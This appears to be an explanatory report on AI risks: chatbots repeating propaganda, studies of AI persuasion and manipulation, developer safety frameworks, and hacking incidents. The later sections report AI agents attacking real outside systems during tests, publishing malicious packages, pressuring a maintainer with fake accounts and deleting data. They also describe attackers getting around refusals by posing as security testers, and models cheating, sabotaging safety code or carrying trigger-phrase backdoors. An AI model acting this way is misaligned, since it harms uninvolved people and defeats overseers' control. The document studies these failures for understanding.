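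GDI favours exclusion lists, which stop a chatbot from retrieving known propaganda sites. It tested a list of 191 sites on Claude. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for one with it. But the list made no clear difference to whether Claude agreed with the claim. Claude agreed in 10 answers in one condition and 13 in the other, and GDI considers these numbers too small to show an effect. A larger test may not show a big effect either, because other sites copy the stories. The list might also remove a useful clue, since Claude's warning about Volnoye depended on seeing that all the reports came from Russian state media. And the Talarico video spread on X, which search companies are unlikely to exclude.

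Adding context to the answer looks like the most promising of these measures because it can work before anyone has published a rebuttal. The answer would identify who is making the claim and warn that the chatbot found no independent confirmation. Alyukov and colleagues propose that search engines pass their data-void warnings to chatbots that use their results. A true accusation can also start with a single unconfirmed source, and readers would still see it with a warning, whereas an exclusion list or a refusal might hide it.

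The warning has to come early, though. Meta AI falsely told NPR's testers that a French magazine had reported that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers were staying in France illegally, and it didn't mention the lack of official confirmation until the sixth paragraph. Morgan Wack, who studies digital persuasion at the University of Zurich, doubted that a caveat after so much repetition did much good.

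### A malicious person who is not the user

The people who made the Talarico video intended harm and probably misused a video generator to make it. But nothing suggests that they used Gemini or Copilot, so calling the chatbots' part "misuse by the user" would blame a voter who was trying to check a rumour. On the grid of intent and knowledge, the case would sit beside the fraudster's e-mail, because someone meant harm and the developers knew of the weakness. The cases differ in that a developer can look for the fraudster among its own users, whereas the chatbots' developers have no malicious user to find.

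The case also revealed no hidden ability, because these tools are meant to summarise web pages. Search engines were already returning Kremlin propaganda on thinly covered topics in the 2010s. Google and Microsoft therefore had good reason to expect a false claim like this one, although they could not have known about this particular claim before 20 October.

The weakness is better described as a propensity to pass on claims without mentioning how little evidence supports them. Claude and Mistral repeated the claims in GDI's test equally often, but Claude warned about or contradicted 60% of those it repeated, compared with 20% for Mistral. A gap that wide suggests that developers have considerable control over this propensity, even though they can't control what other people publish.

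## Persuasion, which OpenAI and Google classify differently

Chatbots can change people's minds by arguing with them, which goes beyond repeating a story that someone else planted. This ability creates risks both from misuse and from the model's own latent capabilities. A propagandist could, for example, run a bot that talks voters out of supporting a candidate. An update may also make a model more persuasive without anyone intending it, and a model may press a user towards a view that nobody told it to promote.

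Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does, including honest argument, such as a doctor explaining the evidence for a vaccine. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation as persuasion that deliberately gets around a person's ability to reason. A salesman who invents a deadline is manipulating the customer in this sense.

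### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provides much of the evidence, from three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 models, and rated it again. The researchers told the model which side to argue and usually gave it a strategy, such as telling stories or citing evidence. They compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If ratings averaged 60 after the persuasive conversations and 51 in the control group, the effect would be 9 points. This doesn't mean that 9% of voters would change their vote, because the ratings only measure agreement with one statement.

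A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% more than a 200-word message by the same model, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later.

Larger models were more persuasive, but only by about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in computing power. Post-training could matter more. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o moved opinions by 8.6 points and the March 2025 version by 11.8, although the two were probably the same size. The researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed. A developer would only notice that an update had made its model more persuasive if it measured persuasion.

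Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make chatbots more persuasive. They trained a scoring model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's opinion. The chatbot then wrote at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest score. This raised the effect of a small open-weight model, with 8 billion parameters, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 GPT-4o. A propagandist could run a model of that size on a laptop, but would need more than the laptop to use this method, because the scoring model was a version of GPT-4o.

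Tailoring the arguments to the listener, a common fear, added only about 0.4 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence helped much more, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Across the strategies, each additional checkable claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

### The cost in accuracy

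A model with web access checked 466,769 of those claims and rated 81% of them accurate. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of professional fact-checkers. The settings that made a chatbot more persuasive also tended to make it less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies.

The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations of this kind contained about 22 claims, 30% of them inaccurate. The average conversation in the experiments had 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. That works out to six or seven inaccurate claims per conversation with the most persuasive chatbot, compared with about one in the average conversation.

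The falsehoods don't seem to have made the chatbots more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, its claims became slightly less accurate and it was no more persuasive. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims. A campaigner who asks only for a convincing chatbot may therefore spread misinformation.

### Chatbots against debaters and fundraisers

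The marginal risk depends on how persuasive a human campaigner would have been. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared recent models with several groups of people arguing by text about the same British policy questions. One group was made up of debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the questions and each did an average of eight hours of paid research. The models moved opinions by about 13 points.

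| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion, in points | The models' lead, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Forty-three of the debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Afterwards they moved opinions by 9.7 points, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. The AI still moved opinions by 4.1 points more.

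Debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the models wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it lost its lead, tying with the coached debaters.

In a covert operation, a bot that pretends to be an ordinary person on social media can't send 300 words within a second of every message, so it would give up much of the advantage that the experiments measured. A chatbot that people know is a chatbot doesn't have this constraint. The covert bot would still argue about as well as an elite debater, for far less money.

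In a separate experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers from a British fundraising firm asked people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The firm had collected money for this charity for years, but canvassers usually work face to face, so the text format may have held them back.

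In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had also gone. These conversations would therefore help a campaign most shortly before a vote, if it could get people to have them. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and that it would be hard to hold people's attention for that long outside a paid survey.

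Participants were also poor at noticing errors. Whether they thought a persuader had made things up had almost no relation to the persuader's share of inaccurate claims. Protection against false claims would have to come mostly from the people who build and deploy the chatbot.

### What the user orders and what the model does anyway

In all these experiments the researchers told the model to persuade, so the results show what a campaigner could get from it. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to separate the effect of an instruction to manipulate from the model's own tendencies. They ran nine studies of Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

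About a third of the participants read information cards instead of talking to an AI. Another third talked to a model that had a hidden goal, such as getting them to put more money into the riskier of two funds. Its instructions did not call for manipulative tactics and told it not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation. The remaining third talked to a model that had a hidden goal and explicit instructions to use manipulative tactics. Because the cards were also one-sided, the comparison shows what a conversation adds to the effect of biased written information.

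The study measured efficacy and propensity separately. Efficacy was how often people changed their beliefs or acted on them, for instance by agreeing to sign a petition or giving up part of a bonus. Propensity was the share of the model's replies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, false promises and invented urgency. Another model counted these replies, but only in the public policy conversations, where the researchers had checked its ratings against human ones.

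The model used manipulative cues in 30.3% of its replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8% when not. If cues occurred independently in each reply, 37% of five-reply conversations without those instructions would contain at least one, compared with 84% with them. Cues probably cluster in certain conversations, in which case both shares would be lower.

A propagandist who tells the model to manipulate gets more than three times as much manipulation, but often little extra persuasion. On public policy, the versions with and without those instructions both beat the cards on three of the four measures of efficacy, and did not differ significantly from each other. In finance, the instructions helped on one measure, strengthening a belief that the participant already leaned towards. The exception was health, where the manipulative version got more people to switch sides than either the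 cards or the other version did. The version without the instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs about health.

Appeals to fear or guilt may have backfired, as people were less likely to change their minds in conversations that contained them. People were more likely to change their minds when the model disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. A model might appeal to guilt because the person is already resisting.

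The 8.8% figure is the rate at which Gemini manipulated people when it had a hidden goal but no instructions about how to achieve it. That is closer to a shop's chatbot told to sell the expensive mattress than to a model manipulating people unprompted. To find out what the model does when someone just wants advice, the study would have needed another group, who talked to a model with no goal of its own.

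The eight cues also leave out false statements of fact. A chatbot that made 22 claims, a third of them wrong, could score zero for propensity if it used none of the cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt. Yet conversations with many claims were the most persuasive in the British experiments.

### Why one test predicts little about the next

Akbulut and colleagues found that results in one subject area did not predict results in another, and that participants in India responded differently from those in the two Western countries. Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026), in *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, found that the models' behaviour also varied between settings. They put six models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, including negotiations and office tasks, and ranked the models by how often they manipulated in each. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two settings put the models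 in the same order, and 0 would mean that the order in one setting does not help predict the order in the other. The average correlation was 0.055. Each correlation is rough because it is based on only six models, but an average that low gives testers little reason to trust results from a single setting.

The triggers for manipulation also varied. A model's instructions and incentives mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting what it was going to do, as in a negotiation, while task difficulty mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting a fact. A developer that varied only the instructions would probably miss much of the factual misrepresentation.

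It is also unclear whether manipulation increases with general ability. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models on 1,000 scenarios each and used another model to score them on 15 manipulative strategies. The four models that scored clearly higher than the rest were all among the five strongest on a public leaderboard of general ability, which suggests that stronger models may manipulate more. But GPT-5.4, the second strongest, was not in the high-scoring group. Its training may explain this, in which case developers have some control over how much their models manipulate.

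### How a capability threshold works

The large AI companies publish their capability thresholds in frameworks. A company chooses a threshold by working out how a model could contribute to a disaster and how capable it would have to be to do so. For example, a model reaches the "High" threshold for biology in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) if it can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known biological threat than the tools available in 2021 could.

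The company then tests each new model against the threshold. OpenAI tests a version that rarely refuses, using the best available tools, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds an alert threshold, intended to warn that a model may reach the actual threshold before its next full assessment.

If a model reaches the threshold, the company has to add safeguards and judge whether they are good enough. At OpenAI, a model that is High in biology needs protection against misuse before release, and tighter security against theft of its weights. A group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders, who decide. The framework also has a "Critical" threshold for abilities that would create a new kind of threat, and a model that reaches it needs safeguards even during development. According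 to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, Astra was the first model to reach the Critical threshold, for its ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems.

A threshold describes an ability, so it applies whether or not anyone means harm. The safeguards, however, depend on whether the harm might come from a user or the model. OpenAI lists refusals, monitoring, and allowing access only to people it trusts as safeguards against malicious users. For a misaligned model, it lists training the model to follow instructions and human values, overseeing its actions, and restricting what it can do.

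### Why OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI originally planned to track persuasion as a severe risk, alongside cyberattacks, weapons and AI that copies itself, according to its statement for the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023. The first version of its framework, published that December, included persuasion as a tracked category (OpenAI, 2023).

The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in April 2025, removed persuasion from the tracked categories. OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do in 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI wrote that the risks of persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of them needed solutions at the level of society,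 but it did not go through the criteria one by one.

Severity is the obvious obstacle, since a stolen election might do enormous damage without killing anyone or causing a financial loss anyone could calculate. The other criteria are less clear. Propagandists were persuading people long before 2021, but a risk also counts as new if the same result was previously impossible at that cost, so a cheap chatbot that argues as well as a champion debater might qualify. Persuasion also seems fairly measurable, at least in experiments, although the large studies came out after OpenAI's decision.

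In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would handle persuasion outside that framework from then on. It would rely on the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, and on rules against using its products for political campaigning or lobbying. It would also continue to investigate misuse, including influence operations.

In May 2026, OpenAI listed harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. The framework sets out three tiers of ability for each of hacking, weapons and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing a model beforehand. The document did not restore a persuasion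 category to the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still calls the foundation of its approach.

### Google's threshold for manipulation

Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, says that Google bases its tests of models for this ability on evaluations like those in DeepMind's study.

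Under version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, a model reaches the threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations, so that severe harm could reasonably follow. Google puts no number on "substantially" and marks the threshold as exploratory. It recommends securing the model's weights at the same level as those of models that reach the hacking threshold. It argues against more expensive security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can build defences against it.

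Google's framework lists the manipulation threshold under misuse, next to weapons and hacking. A separate section covers misalignment and models that speed up AI research. Google defines misuse here as threat actors using a model's abilities to cause harm, so the manipulation threshold is meant for cases where somebody uses the model as a tool.

Version 3.1 also has lower thresholds for weapons and misalignment, which trigger lighter measures. It has none for manipulation, so a moderately manipulative model could be released without extra safeguards under the framework.

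Google measures the added harm against a world without generative AI, so the baseline doesn't move with every release. But new releases can still affect its decision about whether the remaining risk is acceptable, because Google may take into account that another company's public model is just as capable and less well protected. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, though OpenAI promises to announce any such adjustment and to keep its own safeguards stricter than the other company's.

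### Testing before release or watching afterwards

OpenAI's preference for monitoring makes most sense for influence operations, because testing a model can't show whether an operation would reach an audience. Persuasion also has no clear level at which it becomes dangerous. An attacker's program either gets into a system or doesn't, but a rise in a chatbot's effect on opinion from 9 points to 13 doesn't mark any similar change. Google's threshold has this problem too, since two reasonable people could read the same results and disagree about whether a model had reached it.

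Good tests are also slow. Testing Gemini 3 Pro took nine studies with thousands of people, and developers release updates every few months or faster. Having models play the participants could save time, but in simulated conversations run by Akbulut and colleagues, the model used manipulative cues more often than it did with real people. It would also be unethical for researchers to let a model seriously harm people to find out whether it can; in the finance studies, participants risked a bonus of about a pound.

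Monitoring starts only after release, and often after the harm. The Iranian operators behind Bogus Bylines had been placing articles for more than a year when OpenAI reported banning their accounts. A persuasion threshold would not have stopped them either, since all they needed was fluent English. Monitoring also misses open-weight models. DeepMind's model was most effective in finance, and a rule against political campaigning doesn't cover someone who uses a chatbot to sell worthless investments, although fraud breaks other rules.

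A developer can do both, and Google also monitors its models after release. The evidence so far supports measuring persuasion before release more strongly than it supports setting a fixed threshold. The change in GPT-4o between August 2024 and March 2025 was large enough for an experiment to detect, and outsiders could have judged it if OpenAI had published a persuasion score with each update. Nobody has yet shown what score should make a safeguard compulsory.

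### When nobody orders the manipulation

Although the companies disagree about testing, both mainly treat persuasion of the public as something a malicious user does. That doesn't cover a model that manipulates someone without instructions to do so. In that case, as with planted falsehoods, there is no malicious user to ban. Google's examples of safeguards against misuse include checking users' identities and moderating their accounts, which wouldn't help, and safety training, which might.

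The classification also affects which evidence Google's framework lists for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The list for misalignment includes the model's propensities, while the list for misuse includes the safeguards, the scale of the release, rival models and past incidents, but not propensities. Neither list is meant to be complete, so Google could still consider the 8.8% figure in a decision about manipulation, but the framework gives it no obvious place there.

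Both companies plan for a model that deceives its overseers. OpenAI's framework has a research category for models that undermine safeguards, including by deception, and Google has a threshold for models that can get around basic oversight. For misalignment, Google also reviews risky uses inside the company, whereas its misuse rules require a review only before external release. If a model talked a Google engineer into skipping a safety check, the misalignment section would apply, even though the same ability is classed as harmful manipulation in the misuse section.

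OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, organises safeguards by stage instead. It covers containment during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and protection against both misuse and misalignment after release. This could suit persuasion better because the company doesn't have to decide in advance whether a user or the model will be at fault.

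Ordinary users remain the hardest group to protect. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update in the same month that it dropped persuasion from its framework. Keeping the category would probably not have prevented the release, because the harm from flattery falls far short of thousands of deaths. A routine test of how the model treats people who have given it no goal might have caught the problem, but DeepMind's study, though large, included no such group.

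## Break-ins by AI agents, with and without a human attacker

Anthropic's Claude models have broken into real organisations' computer systems in two cases, and a person meant harm in only the first. In 2025, spies used Claude to steal information. In 2026, testers measuring how well Claude could hack discovered that it had attacked outsiders. Anthropic already knew that its models could hack, so neither case revealed a hidden ability like those of GPT-3.

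### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on some Claude accounts and attributed it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a small number of cases.

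The attackers chose the targets and built a system that assigned tasks to several copies of Claude through Claude Code, a tool that lets the model run commands on a computer. Claude surveyed the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by how useful it looked. People made about four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as when to move from surveying a network to breaking in. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

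If staff time were the group's only limit, handing over 80% to 90% of the work would let the same people run five to ten times as many operations. The real gain was probably smaller, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. The group relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, so the model mainly saved labour rather than supplying new techniques. Critics complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces that would let others investigate the attack. Without them, the 80% to 90% figure is also hard to check.

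Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks like this. The attackers got around the training by telling Claude they worked for a cybersecurity company testing a client's defences, and by splitting the attack into small tasks that each looked harmless. Anthropic spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It banned accounts as it identified them, warned the affected organisations and shared what it had learned with the authorities.

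### Tests that reached real systems

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations. In August it found a fourth incident, from January. In September it published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which covers all four and analyses the first three in depth.

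All four happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a practice network. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left a connection open. The instructions did not list the systems Claude was allowed to attack. The filters that normally block hacking were off, as is standard in tests of hacking ability.

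In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software, in the hope that its fictional target would install it. It spent most of its nearly 1,900 actions getting past the site's sign-up checks. Fifteen outside computers installed the package. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new software for threats. One computer leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to get into its owner's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

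An unreleased research model lost its target when the practice machine shut down after 24 hours. It searched for the machine and broke into unrelated companies' systems nearby on the network, then stopped after recognising a real company's name. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems after it could not abort its task.

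The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a separate incident in July, after deliberately connecting the models to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. The worst was an attempted supply-chain attack, which targets victims through software they rely on. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, and AISI found no resulting harm.

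The testers wanted the models to attack practice systems, but the models attacked strangers, which nobody wanted. That leaves three possible explanations: the testers made errors, the models mistook the real internet for a simulation, or the models were misaligned.

### How much operator error explains

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures, and TechSpot quotes it blaming a "failure of operational security". The testers' errors mattered. Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

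AISI made mistakes too. Cyber Daily reports that the institute had set up its tasks incorrectly, so they had no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this had pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. AISI also hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering, which means tricking people into helping with an attack. It said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

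An experiment with Anthropic's research model best supports this explanation. Researchers replayed the run with one change to the instructions, which now let the model end the task without penalty if the environment had failed. The model quit within four turns of its target disappearing every time. The original test had not given it that option, so a better-designed test might have ended at that point.

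But operator error explains how the models could reach other people's systems much better than it explains why they attacked them. Different models behave differently in the same set-up, so the set-up can't be the whole explanation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI researchers put eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises, each with a tempting outside target that was off limits. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to that target in 60% of runs, and two other models never did.

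### How much a mistaken belief explains

The models may have attacked real systems because they thought the systems were part of the exercise. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote this in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before acting. Such exercises do contain imitation websites and invented employees. Some of the evidence was also confusing. The research model noticed that a well-known public file store was missing and that some replies were implausibly fast.

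The research model's behaviour fits this explanation fairly well. It spent about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a replica, and stopped attacking when it recognised a real company. But the stop may have been luck. When Anthropic replayed the run from that point for up to ten actions, the model backed off 5.5% of the time. If it had the same independent chance of backing off in every ten actions, it would have had about a 57% chance of continuing for another 100.

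Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise authorised the attack. When researchers added clues that it was not authorised to attack, it did so much less often.

Mythos 5's behaviour is the hardest to excuse, because the model could recognise evidence that a system was real but mostly failed to do so during the task. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result it had received during the run, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79% of the results as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly treated evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

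The company's researchers then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the internet was real, such as genuine-looking security certificates. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it took the harmful step was about 45% with or without the added signs. If a mistaken belief had been driving the attack, correcting the belief should have lowered that share.

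Anthropic therefore withdrew its earlier account and conceded that Claude's writing alone did not justify such strong claims about what Claude believed. AISI had been more cautious from the start. AISI's researchers said in August that they did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

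### Attacks that continued when the target was real

AISI's replay produced the most troubling evidence for misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues gave Mythos 5 a summary of its work up to the moment before it submitted the malicious code, and had it resume the task from there. They first removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real. The model continued for up to 50 turns, while a simulator with no internet access responded to its actions.

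The additions did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, though with so few runs the true rate could be as low as about 89% (at 95% confidence). The researchers counted preparing an attack as continuing it, so some runs may have ended without malicious code reaching the maintainer. When they also added a section telling the model not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

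The researchers also stopped the model at the same point and asked it about the situation. With only about four additions, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Most of the other models they tested showed a similar gap between answers and actions, though for some it nearly vanished when they asked only whether the maintainer was real.

Anthropic got a more reassuring result from its own incident. When researchers added a line to the latest output stating unambiguously that the host was on the public internet, Mythos 5 never went ahead with its original upload, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead. The position of the warning may explain some of the difference from AISI's result. Anthropic separately tried reminding the model which systems were in scope, and varied how many turns it then took before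 the researchers checked whether it had stopped:

| Turns since the reminder | Replays in which Mythos 5 stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

AISI put its corrections in a summary and then let the model work for up to 50 turns, so their influence may have faded along the way. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is correct, the same problem could affect ordinary long tasks, where a user typically gives the rules once at the beginning.

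Järviniemi and colleagues call Mythos 5's behaviour "motivated reasoning", meaning that the model tended to reach whatever conclusion let it finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often gave worthless reasons for saying no. In 90% of its answers it cited a file in the project meant for AI coding assistants, though many human programmers have such files in their projects. In 12% it treated the 2026 date as a sign of a simulation, although the model was released in June 2026.

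The researchers identified 15 kinds of bad argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. This is weaker evidence of bias than it sounds, because the maintainer was real, so arguments that he was simulated were more likely to be bad. A fairer test would include a simulated maintainer and check whether the model made bad arguments that he was real. Mythos 5 also made more of these errors than less capable Claude models did, which is more convincing evidence of bias.

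Misalignment requires a model to act knowingly, and the evidence on that point is mixed. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when researchers said its answer was a private note that the operators would not read, compared with 13% otherwise. Tools for reading the model's internal state found signs that it treated the internet as real in 19% of the actions where its written reasoning called the internet simulated. But these tools can produce false readings, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone. Anthropic calls the behaviour misaligned and divides it into biased reasoning and recklessness. "Reckless" seems the safer description, since it requires only that the model kept going despite signs of danger.

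The models also stayed on task. Anthropic found no sign that they had goals of their own, worked with other agents or tried to hide their actions from the testers.

### A known ability and an underestimated tendency

These tests were meant to measure hacking skill. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists earlier studies of how well models attack computer systems, one of which found that the length of the tasks they could complete alone was doubling every few months. The surprise was therefore the models' propensity to use a known skill against people outside the exercise, as they did here.

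Anthropic and AISI already knew that models tended to behave this way, but had underestimated how far it could go. In the system card for Mythos 5, the safety document published with the model in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. A week before its security team noticed the incident, AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its hacking evaluations.

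The system card also rated Mythos 5's behaviour as roughly comparable to that of the earlier Opus 4.8. In AISI's 100 simulated exercises, the two were far apart:

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
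| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Two of the low scores may understate the models' propensity to attack. Opus 4.8 filled its context window in 153 of 200 runs and might have attacked more often if those runs had lasted longer. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mostly because it expected the attack to fail. A more capable model with the same propensity might have gone ahead, so an increase in ability can reveal a propensity that was already there.

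The high score for GPT-6 Astra is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs the model wrote, correctly, that the results it was seeing were fabricated. It still broke the rules of the exercise, but it might behave differently on the real internet.

Tests by different groups can also disagree widely. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. The two newer models scored 1% or less in UK AISI's tests. Both groups found a large improvement since Mythos 5, but neither group's results are a good guide to how often these models would misbehave in real use. UK AISI says that finding out whether a model will misbehave is a significantly harder scientific problem than finding out what it can do.

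### Where such a tendency might come from

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it misbehave much more widely. Jan Betley and colleagues described this effect, called emergent misalignment, in *Emergent Misalignment* in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples, none of which concerned ethics or AI. In each example, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them.

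The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On eight questions they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o never gave such answers. The rate was about 6% on a wider set of questions fixed in advance, which better reflects how common the effect was.

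A control experiment suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. When the users in the training examples said they needed insecure code for a security class, the model learned to write the same code without the wider misconduct. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger phrase. It gave misaligned answers almost exclusively when the phrase was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found the model well-behaved.

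Later work made emergent misalignment easier to produce and to reverse. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters. OpenAI researchers found an internal pattern, associated with a "toxic persona", that helped control the behaviour, and they reversed most of the misalignment by training on a few hundred good examples.

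An Anthropic study from November 2025 comes closest to the hacking incidents. Researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks that rewarded cheating. The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that the training had not rewarded. When asked to work on code for AI safety research, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting prevented most of the wider misconduct, presumably because the model no longer associated cheating with being a bad assistant.

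These experiments show that developers can accidentally give a model a harmful propensity while training it for something else, but they don't show that this happened to Mythos 5. Betley's models became hostile on unrelated subjects, whereas Mythos 5 focused narrowly on its assigned task. AISI's researchers suspect that training rewarded reasoning that let the model finish its work, whether or not the reasoning was sound, but they had no access to the training data. Anthropic had access and found no single root cause. It found examples of biased reasoning in the training runs, but they did not become more common as training went on, which is some evidence against AISI's suspicion.

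### Bans in one case, retraining in the other

Anthropic responded to the spies with much the same measures that OpenAI uses against propagandists. There was no account to close after the tests, because the testers themselves gave the instructions.

Anthropic instead looked for training tasks that encouraged misconduct so it could fix or remove them, and expanded its alignment training. It added a misconfigured exercise with no legitimate solution to its pre-release tests, and set requirements for outside partners who run models without filters. It also gave the evaluation organisation METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". AISI tightened its network controls, started building real-time monitoring and searched about 40,000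 old transcripts for similar behaviour.
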